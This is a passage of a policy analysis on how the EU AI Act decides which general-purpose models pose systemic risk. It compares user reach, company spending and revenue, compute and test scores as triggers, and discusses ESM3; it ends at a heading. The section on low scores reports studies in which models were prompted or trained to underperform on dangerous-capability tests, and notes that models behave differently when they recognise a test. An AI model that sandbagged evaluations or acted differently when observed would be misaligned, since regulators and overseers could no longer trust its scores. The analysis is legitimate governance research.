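Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. They exclude people who only read an article that the chatbot wrote, because otherwise almost every internet user would count toward the reach of every major model.

They would have whoever makes a model available report the numbers. This includes the developer, but also cloud companies that offer other developers' models and firms that run a model for their own staff. Each month, these hosts would report three figures for every general-purpose model they offer:

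- registered users of a website or app who sent the model more than a set number of requests
- internet addresses that did the same without registering
- customers who did so through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model

The authority would add up the reports for each model and compare the total with a threshold. Röttger and colleagues don't specify how many requests someone must make to count as a user, but they want the minimum to be above one, so that a single visit isn't enough, and low enough to include casual users.

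They reject easier sources of data. Downloads and social media mentions show how popular a model is, but not how many people in the EU used it last month. Surveys don't work either, because most people know they use ChatGPT but not which version of which model answers them.

Nobody knows how users are distributed across models, so Röttger and colleagues offer only rough figures for the cut-offs. Hosts would have to report once they had thousands of users, a threshold that Röttger and colleagues expect to cover hundreds of hosts. Reach would count towards a model's systemic risk only if the model had millions of users. The authority could find workable numbers by collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold. Röttger and colleagues do not address whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

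### Where the count goes wrong

Users are hardest to count when they reach a model through another company's product. Suppose 12,000 businesses use a model through its developer's API, and 1,000 of them run chatbots with 3,000 users each. About three million people use the model, but the developer sees only 12,000 customers. If all 1,000 businesses reported their own users, the total would be 3,012,000. This counts the 1,000 businesses as well as their users, but Röttger and colleagues are right that such double counting hardly matters.

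The reporting threshold matters more. If it were 5,000 users, none of the 1,000 businesses would have to report, and the official count would stay at 12,000. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large hosts to serve most users, in which case the undercount would usually be smaller. It would be largest for models that developers sell mainly as components for other products, and a flaw in one of those models could spread furthest through the economy.

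Open-weight models raise a different problem. Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model on their own computers because they doubt that such use adds up to millions. The companies that host open models would report, but the developer would not see those reports and could learn the total only from the authority. This conflicts with one of the study's requirements, that providers be able to check the measure fairly easily.

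The count is also per model, not per product. If six million people in the EU used a chatbot that divided them equally among three models, each model would have two million users, and none would reach a threshold of three million. A provider that replaced its model every few months would restart the count each time.

Even a perfect count of users would come too late. If the number of users triggered the duty to evaluate a model, that duty would begin when millions of people were already using it. Some models may also never have many users. A developer might sell a model that is excellent at hacking to 200 vetted security firms, and one careless or dishonest customer would be enough for a serious attack.

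### Reach as a supplement

Criteria based on reach and capability therefore identify different problems, and replacing capability with reach would exempt some of the most dangerous models. Röttger and colleagues warn that even adding reach to capability could burden more providers and draw attention away from frontier risks. The regulator would need experts on social harm as well as security, and some governments see bias as a political subject rather than a safety problem.

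The duties of the upper tier may also not help much. Röttger and colleagues found that all four main risks in a draft of the Code of Practice came from frontier capabilities, while discrimination and harm to democratic processes were secondary. Protecting a model against theft, for example, does nothing about political slant. Providers could include tests for bias in their risk reports, and Röttger and colleagues think most of the duties are general enough to apply. Still, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, sensibly argue that policies with different aims need different criteria for whom they cover, and that rules on discrimination concern different systems and companies from rules on frontier risks.

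The number of users is most useful when a model's capabilities don't settle whether to designate it. If two models score just below the best and one has 50 million users in the EU while the other has 50,000, the Commission has a good reason to designate the first. A fault in its safeguards would expose more people, and more users might try to misuse it. User numbers may matter most for the smaller, cheaper models that some developers offer alongside their largest ones, because these can be trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and still have a huge number of users.

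### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced models instead of deciding which models are dangerous enough to regulate. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

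They accept that a legal trigger can be a proxy, but think training compute is a poor one and getting worse. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly used less than the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They also doubt that a law could use dangerous abilities as the trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

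Their more original argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign state could steal a secret training method and build a powerful model of its own, or an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might do what one large model can do, even if each took little compute to train. A rule that covers only models above a threshold could miss all of these dangers.

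Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail. They can approve medicines one at a time, since a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. AI developers keep changing their models after release, and regulating the company avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A developer could instead report regularly on dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models.

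A spending threshold also has practical advantages. A company knows its research budget before it starts a training run, and before it can be sure how much compute the run will use. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the group of leading companies to change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to revise the threshold less often. Small companies would also be exempt.

### Objections to a size test

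A company could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply convincingly that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, where they can treat companies under common control as one. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would also be easy to spot.

If the ability to help with biological weapons spread to smaller developers' models, well behind the frontier, rules for the largest companies would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this problem, though they argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own. The problem could come quickly, because the compute needed for a given ability is falling fast.

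A size test can also be unfair to large developers, because a company that spends billions but builds mediocre models would have the same duties as the leader. That is tolerable if the duties mostly involve publishing information, but harder to justify if they are as demanding as those in Article 55.

In Europe there is also a legal obstacle. Article 51 classifies models, so the Commission could not switch to classifying companies unless the Parliament and the Council changed the law.

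### Compute and revenue in California and New York

Two American states combine a compute threshold with a revenue test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

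The revenue test determines how much a developer must do. Under *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, summarise their risk assessments at each release, and report regularly to the state on the risks of using their models internally.

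New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), has the same two thresholds. New York first defined large developers by compute and switched to revenue in an amendment this year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules apply only to large frontier developers and can reach $1 million for a first violation.

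Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents of the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions the worry that companies will stay just below one of the thresholds or restructure to avoid the revenue test. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder to avoid the test by restructuring. But revenue is a worse measure than spending for young companies, since a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything.

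The compute test causes a larger gap, because a developer's size matters only after it has trained a frontier model. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models were thought to exceed 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's latest models did not, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models also fall below the threshold, so they are not frontier models under either state's law.

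California's SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue is a simple test, and for companies that publish audited accounts it is far easier to verify than compute. The department can only make recommendations. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) contrasts this with the AI Act, under which the Commission can amend the thresholds itself, and recommends that Congress commission a federal definition based on capabilities.

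### The same model under different rules

These rules give very different results for Llama 3.1 405B. It was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so if Meta released it today, the AI Act would presume that it had high-impact capabilities.

In California and New York, the same model reaches only 38 percent of the compute threshold, so it is not a frontier model. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, but that does not change Llama's status. If Meta had trained another model above 10^26 FLOP, the company would be a large frontier developer, yet its framework would still have to cover only its frontier models. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule, Meta's spending would almost certainly bring the whole company under regulation, regardless of how much compute any one model used.

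The result is different for a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, spends $1.5 billion on research and earns $40 million. The AI Act would presume that its model belongs in the upper tier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover the company. California would require only the basic disclosures and incident reports.

Other American proposals combine the criteria differently. The table includes a Michigan bill, described in the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, and SB 27, a California bill from December 2026 that would limit how much computing power the largest developers use for AI research.

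| Law or proposal | Compute test | Size test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | Model above 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Model above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | None | More than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development |
| Michigan's House Bill 4668 | None | At least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model |
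| California's SB 27 | At least one model above 10^25 FLOP | More than $1 billion in 12 months on frontier AI research and development |

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how SB 27 combines a low compute threshold with a $1 billion spending test. This answers a common complaint about low thresholds. In late November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it could impose costs on smaller developers. That threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Adding the spending test leaves small developers alone while catching efficient models from rich companies. The combination would still miss an efficient model from a small developer, which a European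 regulator could reach only by looking at what the model can do.

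## Can test scores be trusted as a legal trigger?

A regulator can only catch a capable model from a small developer by testing it. Researchers can tolerate a score that changes with the test settings, but a legal trigger needs a result that both the regulator and the provider accept. This is because a provider whose model meets the trigger takes on costly duties and risks fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The provider also runs most of the tests itself.

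### Scores come late

Test scores for a finished model reach the Commission months later than a notice based on training compute can. A provider can send that notice just before the training run starts, and Erben and colleagues put a typical run at two to six months. If the danger is misuse by the public, the delay does little harm as long as somebody tests the model before release. The delay matters more for theft and for accidents inside the company, which can happen as soon as the model works.

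The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident of that sort, since OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the case fell into a "murky area" for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

Forecasts can shorten the wait for test scores. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, and Ruan and colleagues successfully predicted scores for future models, which shows that benchmark scores are partly predictable. Erben and colleagues mention asking providers to predict a model's results before full training begins. These predictions would help the AI Office plan its work, but they would be a poor trigger because providers make them, and it would be hard to tell a deliberately low forecast from a mistake.

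### What a low score leaves open

A model that solves a task has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been given too little time or the wrong tools. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's best performance "elicitation". Bad luck can also hide an ability. A model that breaks into a test network in 10 percent of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), yet an attacker who runs it 20 times has about an 88 percent chance of getting in at least once.

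*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) writes the expected success rate as

A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B)

M is the model, and the other six letters describe the test. π is the protocol by which the model attempts the tasks, D is the mix of tasks, I is the information the model can see, E is the environment it works in, H is the harness (the software that connects it to its tools) and B is the budget. A measured score is an estimate for one combination of these seven, so a pass mark means little unless the rule also fixes the six test conditions.

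The token budget alone can matter a great deal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added existing results from two hacking tests, for 12 models in all. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five benchmarks, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, they raised the budget from about 64,000 tokens to 5 million. The models could also summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the tester told the model whether each answer was right.

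Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks) kept rising as budgets grew well past the usual size. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. A test with a small budget may therefore most understate the capabilities of the newest models, which Article 51 is supposed to find. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and regard their results as a lower bound on what a determined user could get.

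The effect also differs between models of the same generation. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave two models the same 161 tasks at three levels of reasoning effort and counted the tasks each model solved in all three attempts.

| Reasoning effort | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 32.3% | 57.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 61.5% |
| High | 55.9% | 60.2% |

If the pass mark were 50 percent, Gemini's legal status would depend on one setting, while GPT-5.4 would pass at all three. A larger budget doesn't always raise a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger token budget on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

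The results for Gemini and GPT-5.4 suggest that a modest set-up lowers some models' scores by more points than others'. This weakens Hobbhahn and colleagues' argument that a regulator doesn't need the best possible set-up because it only has to compare models. McFadyen and colleagues have a better remedy, which is to report each model's score as a curve over a wide range of budgets and compare models at the same budget.

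The drawback is the cost. At full budget, their five main benchmarks could use up to 27 billion tokens per model, even without repeating the runs with feedback. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the maximum would be about $27,000 for all five, well above Hobbhahn and colleagues' limit of about $1,000 per benchmark. Many attempts stop early, so the actual cost would be lower.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

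*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise AI benchmarks. The researchers all work for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but don't speak for the Commission. Because the review covers only critical publications, it is a good guide to what can go wrong with benchmarks but not to how often it does.

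A main concern with test scores is validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure. One image model that seemed good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Its performance dropped by over 20 percent after researchers removed the images with drains. Professional exams have a milder version of this problem. A model can do well on a bar exam because it has absorbed a lot of legal text, but answering exam questions is a small part of a lawyer's work.

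Poor validity is a bigger problem for tests of dangerous abilities than for the relative comparison in Article 51, since a bar exam might rank models correctly even if none of them could practise law. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that many widely used safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A regulator that added one of these benchmarks to a general index would mostly be measuring general capability again.

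Errors in benchmark questions are also common. Even at the lowest error rate in the review that Stanford HAI cites, about four questions in GPQA Diamond would be faulty, and only three correct answers separate the models ranked first and fifth. Results can also be hard to check. Of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in one study, only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, and at most ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance. A provider could use either omission to challenge a classification in court.

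Eriksson and colleagues conclude that quantitative benchmarks are at present "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of the assurances policymakers want. They would rather standardize the methods for judging whether a benchmark is trustworthy than the benchmarks themselves. A legal trigger would need both, because a provider can't check whether its model reaches a threshold score on an unspecified test.

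### Worn-out and leaked questions

Saturation is the easier problem to predict. Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks were more often saturated and that tests curated by experts lasted longer. They distinguish saturation from "stagnation", in which the leading models get similar scores because none can get further with current methods. A stagnant test may become useful again after a breakthrough, as some did when reasoning models arrived, so a regulator shouldn't drop it too quickly.

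An automatic rule for retiring tests would be hard to write. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated their saturation index using the full number of questions instead of a reduced one, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18 percent remained in the same category. An expert group that reviews the tests every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, would work better than a formula. Using a saturated test in the meantime is cautious, because too many models score above a fixed threshold and few of the best score below it.

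Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data, so the model can answer from memory. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. In a study from October 2024, only nine of 30 models came with a report on the overlap between their training data and the test questions.

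Leaked test questions raise a model's score, so they don't help a provider that wants to avoid the upper tier. The greater danger is that they distort the threshold. If the Commission set the threshold at GPT-4o's score, and GPT-4o had memorised some of the answers, an equally capable new model that had never seen the questions could fall below it.

The usual remedy is to keep the test questions secret, but a regulator that tests a closed model through the company's interface sends the questions to the company's servers. The regulator would need either an enforceable ban on the company keeping the questions or enough questions to use each only once. It also has to keep the questions from the model, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

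### When a low score pays

Companies currently want high scores because they help sell models, but a legal trigger would give some companies a reason to want low ones. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers used prompts to make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping up their scores on tests of harmless ones. The researchers were also able to train models to hide a particular ability or aim for a particular score. The study shows that a company could understate its model's abilities, but it isn't evidence that any company has done so.

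A model might also underperform without anyone asking it to. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises one, even an honest provider could submit a misleading score, and rules against cheating would not prevent this.

Hobbhahn and colleagues think reputation will discourage deliberate underperformance, because customers would take a low score as a sign of a weak model. This is persuasive for well-known general benchmarks, where a provider that reported a low score to the Commission after advertising a high one would have created evidence against itself. It is much less persuasive for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, where a low score is good publicity. A provider just above the threshold might also think it worth losing a point or two to avoid the duties of Article 55.

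### What can a unit of 36 people check?

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff work in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million with which the UK's institute began. It also reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone.

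A unit of 36 people could run ordinary benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues' six benchmarks, with their limit of three working days each, would take one person at most 18 working days per model. Testing all 55 models on Epoch AI's lists for 10^25 FLOP, including the uncertain ones, would take up to 990 working days, or about an eighth of what 36 people can do in a year. Long agent tests and simulated networks such as Zero Energy are far more demanding, and the AI Office also has to handle providers' risk assessments and incident reports.

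Fixed test procedures would cost the office the least. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect their instructions to leave little room to understate a model's capabilities on question-and-answer tests but more on agent tests, for which they would prescribe a minimum set of tools. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on capability thresholds when designing an evaluation, to avoid disputes about them after the results are in.

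Providers now make many of these choices themselves. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that they decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing requires them to disclose that these are decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy would make risk assessments easier to compare, but it is too permissive for a legal trigger, because two providers with equally capable models could make different choices and end up in different tiers.

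Whistleblowers are one defence against deliberate cheating. Training a model to fail a test would probably involve several people, and Erben and colleagues point out that the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. But employees can't report an ability that no one at the company has noticed.

The regulator can find such abilities by running its own tests. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Because its staff is limited, the AI Office would do best to concentrate on models that are near the threshold or whose scores look suspiciously low.

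Hobbhahn and colleagues also propose that if the regulator gets a substantially better result than the provider, using the methods the provider says it used, the regulator's result should prevail. This rule is sound because a model's success on a test is better evidence of its abilities than a failure, but it is too narrow. A regulator that finds an ability by using a larger budget or better tools has also shown that the model has it, and the Commission should be able to use that evidence when it considers designating the model. The rule should also compare average scores, since anyone who repeats a noisy test often enough will eventually get a high score.

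### Compute has some of the same problems

Training compute is easier to forecast than ability, but providers can misreport it too.

| Question | Test scores | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| When is it known? | After training, with rough forecasts earlier | Shortly before training, with a final figure afterwards |
| How much can honest results differ? | By more than 20 points for one model, depending on the settings | By up to a factor of two between counting methods |
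| How could a provider understate it? | By weakening the model or the test set-up | By leaving out operations or hiding a training run |
| What could expose this? | The regulator's own tests, hidden questions, whistleblowers | Records of chips, cloud use and energy, whistleblowers |
| How closely does it track capability? | Directly, for the skills in the test | Indirectly, with large differences between developers |

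A factor-of-two error in training compute equals about five months of growth in the leading models' compute. The uncertainty in Gemini 3 Pro's score on the Epoch index was about as large, so neither measure is clearly more precise. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference between a provider's two compute estimates as evidence of non-compliance. A provider near the threshold could therefore understate its compute considerably without raising suspicion.

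Compute is easier to check than a test score because a training run uses particular chips for a particular time and leaves bills and logs that an inspector can examine. A test score has no single true value to check it against. But even a perfectly accurate compute figure can be a poor guide to capability, as the comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B showed.

### Compute first, then tests

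Because the two measures have different weaknesses, several researchers would use them in sequence. Heim and Koessler, like Koessler and colleagues, argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter and that capability thresholds should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Extending this approach to Article 51 would mean using compute to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide which of them belong in the upper tier.

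To illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of using a compute filter with capability tests, suppose 20 of 300 general-purpose models are truly among the most advanced. The filter selects 100 models, including 19 of those 20, and the tests classify nine in ten models correctly.

| Method | Models tested | Correctly in the upper tier | Wrongly in the upper tier | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
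| Tests alone | 300 | 18 | 28 | 2 |
| Compute, then tests | 100 | 17 | 8 | 3 |

Using both stages reduces false alarms from 81 to 8 and needs a third as many tests as testing every model. It also misses the most models, because either stage can miss one.

One way to reduce the misses is to set the filter low, since testing can clear a model that was flagged unnecessarily but can't identify a risky model that was never tested. At 10^25 FLOP, the filter would exclude DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, but at 3 × 10^24 it would include both. Erben and colleagues' advice to raise the threshold to 10^26 makes sense as long as crossing it brings the full duties of the upper tier, but it would be a mistake for a filter that only decides which models to test. A lower filter would mean more tests, though the early stages of Hobbhahn and colleagues' screening require few resources.

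The other way is to make it harder for a low score to take a model out of the upper tier. A model above the filter could stay in that tier by default until its provider showed that it was well below the line, using a generous test budget and a method the AI Office could repeat. A failed or missing test would then not free a provider from its duties. This would be harder on honest providers of mediocre models, who would have to pay for a thorough test to leave the tier.

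Compute and test scores can also serve as checks on each other. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, since the providers may have underreported it. A score far below what a model's compute would predict is also worth investigating. It might result from deliberate underperformance, or from a faulty run like the one that put DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom of Hobbhahn and colleagues' ranking. These checks work only for large discrepancies, because benchmark scores give a rough estimate of compute.

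Some capable models would still fall below any practical filter. But their developers usually publish their best scores to attract customers, and the AI Office can read those scores for free and then verify them with its own test.

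## What can the Commission do about the threshold, and what has it done?

The AI Act gives the Commission three powers over which models are in the upper tier, the models treated as posing systemic risk. It can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. If the AI Office finds a capable model below the threshold and the provider denies that it belongs in the upper tier, the Commission has to decide. The Commission can also accept a provider's argument that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. It can change the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a legal measure the Commission uses to update or supplement parts of an EU law.

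### Designating a model

To designate a model, the Commission must find that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, lists what the Commission must take into account:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- (c) the training compute, or signs of it such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training
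- (d) the kinds of input and output the model handles, the state of the art for each kind, and specific types such as biological sequences
- (e) results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
- (f) and (g) its reach among business users and registered end users

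Criteria (a) to (c) overlap heavily, because training compute depends mostly on the other two. A small, efficient model will score low on all three, so the Commission would rely mainly on (e) to designate it.

The annex sets no weights for its criteria, and the only number it gives is for business users. Recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so a model can qualify as posing systemic risk without scoring highly on every one. This lets the Commission deal with unusual models, but a provider can't calculate in advance whether its model will qualify.

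The Commission can start the process on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 independent experts, who also advise on how to classify and evaluate models. Under Article 90, as described in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. Under the rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of members must support the alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The alert must also give reasons.

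After an alert, the AI Office informs the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and may then demand documents or test the model. The Commission can also decide to do nothing. The panel could still make up for some of the AI Office's shortage of staff, but its power to send alerts dates only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The provider must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

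### The argument for classifying ESM3

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional shape or its function, and the model fills in the rest. The models are useful for developing vaccines and treatments, but they might also help someone design a pathogen. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present but should.

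Their safety argument divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements in several steps can add up. If an attacker had a 50 percent chance at each of the seven steps, the whole attack would have a 0.8 percent chance of success (0.5^7). Raising the chance to 75 percent in four of the steps would increase the overall chance to 4 percent, five times as much.

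These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Qureshi and colleagues call their ratings subjective and admit that the chain simplifies practical barriers such as getting materials and a laboratory. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the risk in practice. The danger isn't established, but it is plausible enough to justify the assessment that Article 55 would require.

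The legal argument has to show two things, the first being that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, because Article 51 applies only to those. ESM3 can plainly serve as a component in many other products, as the definition requires. It is much less clear that it also meets the definition's requirements of "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It generates new sequences, predicts structures, finds a sequence to fit a given structure, labels functions and refines designs. Those are different tasks, but they all concern proteins. If they were enough, a chess program that plays, analyses old games and composes puzzles might also qualify, yet the Commission treats chess models as too narrow.

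Qureshi and colleagues have a better argument in recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality". A self-supervised model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, as ESM3 does. But recitals are not binding, and the Commission's guidelines count against this argument. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language, or images or video from text. It reasons that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities.

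The compute figure is also inconsistent with the model's reported size and training data. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and give its training data as 771 billion tokens. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 165 times less.

| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Access | Estimated compute for one pass through 771 billion tokens |
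|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | Free to download | 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Medium | 7 billion | Through the company's interface | 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Large | 98 billion | Through the company's interface | 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

To use 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, the small model would have had to train on its data about 165 times, while the large one would have needed only two or three passes. The figure therefore almost certainly belongs to the large model. If so, the small one probably used well under 10^23 FLOP and fails the compute part of the Commission's criterion as well as the language part.

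Qureshi and colleagues worry most about the small version because anyone can download it and run it without supervision. But there is a stronger case for classifying the large version as general-purpose, and that version is available only through an interface with safety filters.

The remaining requirement is equivalent capability. ESM3 falls far short of the best general-purpose models, since it can't hold a conversation or write a program. But Annex XIII tells the Commission to consider the state of the art for each kind of input and output, including biological sequences, which suggests comparing ESM3 with other protein models. Even then, the main evidence that ESM3 is at the frontier is the July 2024 paper that introduced it, which is old for a claim about the state of the art in 2026.

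A more promising route for the Commission would be to rely on the word "impact" and try to show that ESM3 helps an attacker as much as the most advanced chatbots do. This would take an experiment comparing the two, and Qureshi and colleagues don't report one.

On present evidence, ESM3 probably fails the first test, and the case that it passes the second is arguable but incomplete. In the short term, Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines to match. The Commission can rewrite the guidelines without anyone's consent, but because they are not binding, it would still have to defend the broader reading if the provider went to court. Amending the Act to allow designation of models that aren't general-purpose would be legally safer but much slower. Export controls, which Qureshi and colleagues also suggest,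 could limit the spread of such models beyond the EU but wouldn't stop misuse inside it. None of these remedies would recover the copies of the small model that people have already downloaded.

### Arguing a model out of the tier

A provider that wants to contest its model's place in the upper tier must present its arguments when it notifies the European Commission about the model. Article 52, as the Commission publishes it, requires this notification within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of the provider learning that it will. If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the upper tier.

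The early deadline makes compute useful as a warning, but it also makes it harder for a provider with good arguments to show that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. A provider that knew three weeks before the main training run that its model would exceed the threshold would have to notify the Commission a week before the run began. It would have no model to test yet, so its arguments would have to rely on forecasts, smaller versions or the results of similar models.

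The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Because the Commission regards a model as having systemic-risk status from the moment it meets the condition, the provider may have to carry out the extra duties while it waits. A weak model above the threshold can therefore cost its provider money even if the Commission eventually agrees that it is harmless.

Old models also have a problem because the right to a reassessment after six months covers only models that the Commission has designated. Article 52 has no equivalent for models that entered the tier through the compute threshold. Suppose a model passed 10^25 FLOP in 2025, when it was among the best, and 50 newer models have since overtaken it. Its provider had no good argument at notification and has no later opportunity under the article to make one. On this wording, the surest way for such a model to leave the tier is for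 the Commission to raise the threshold.

### Changing the number

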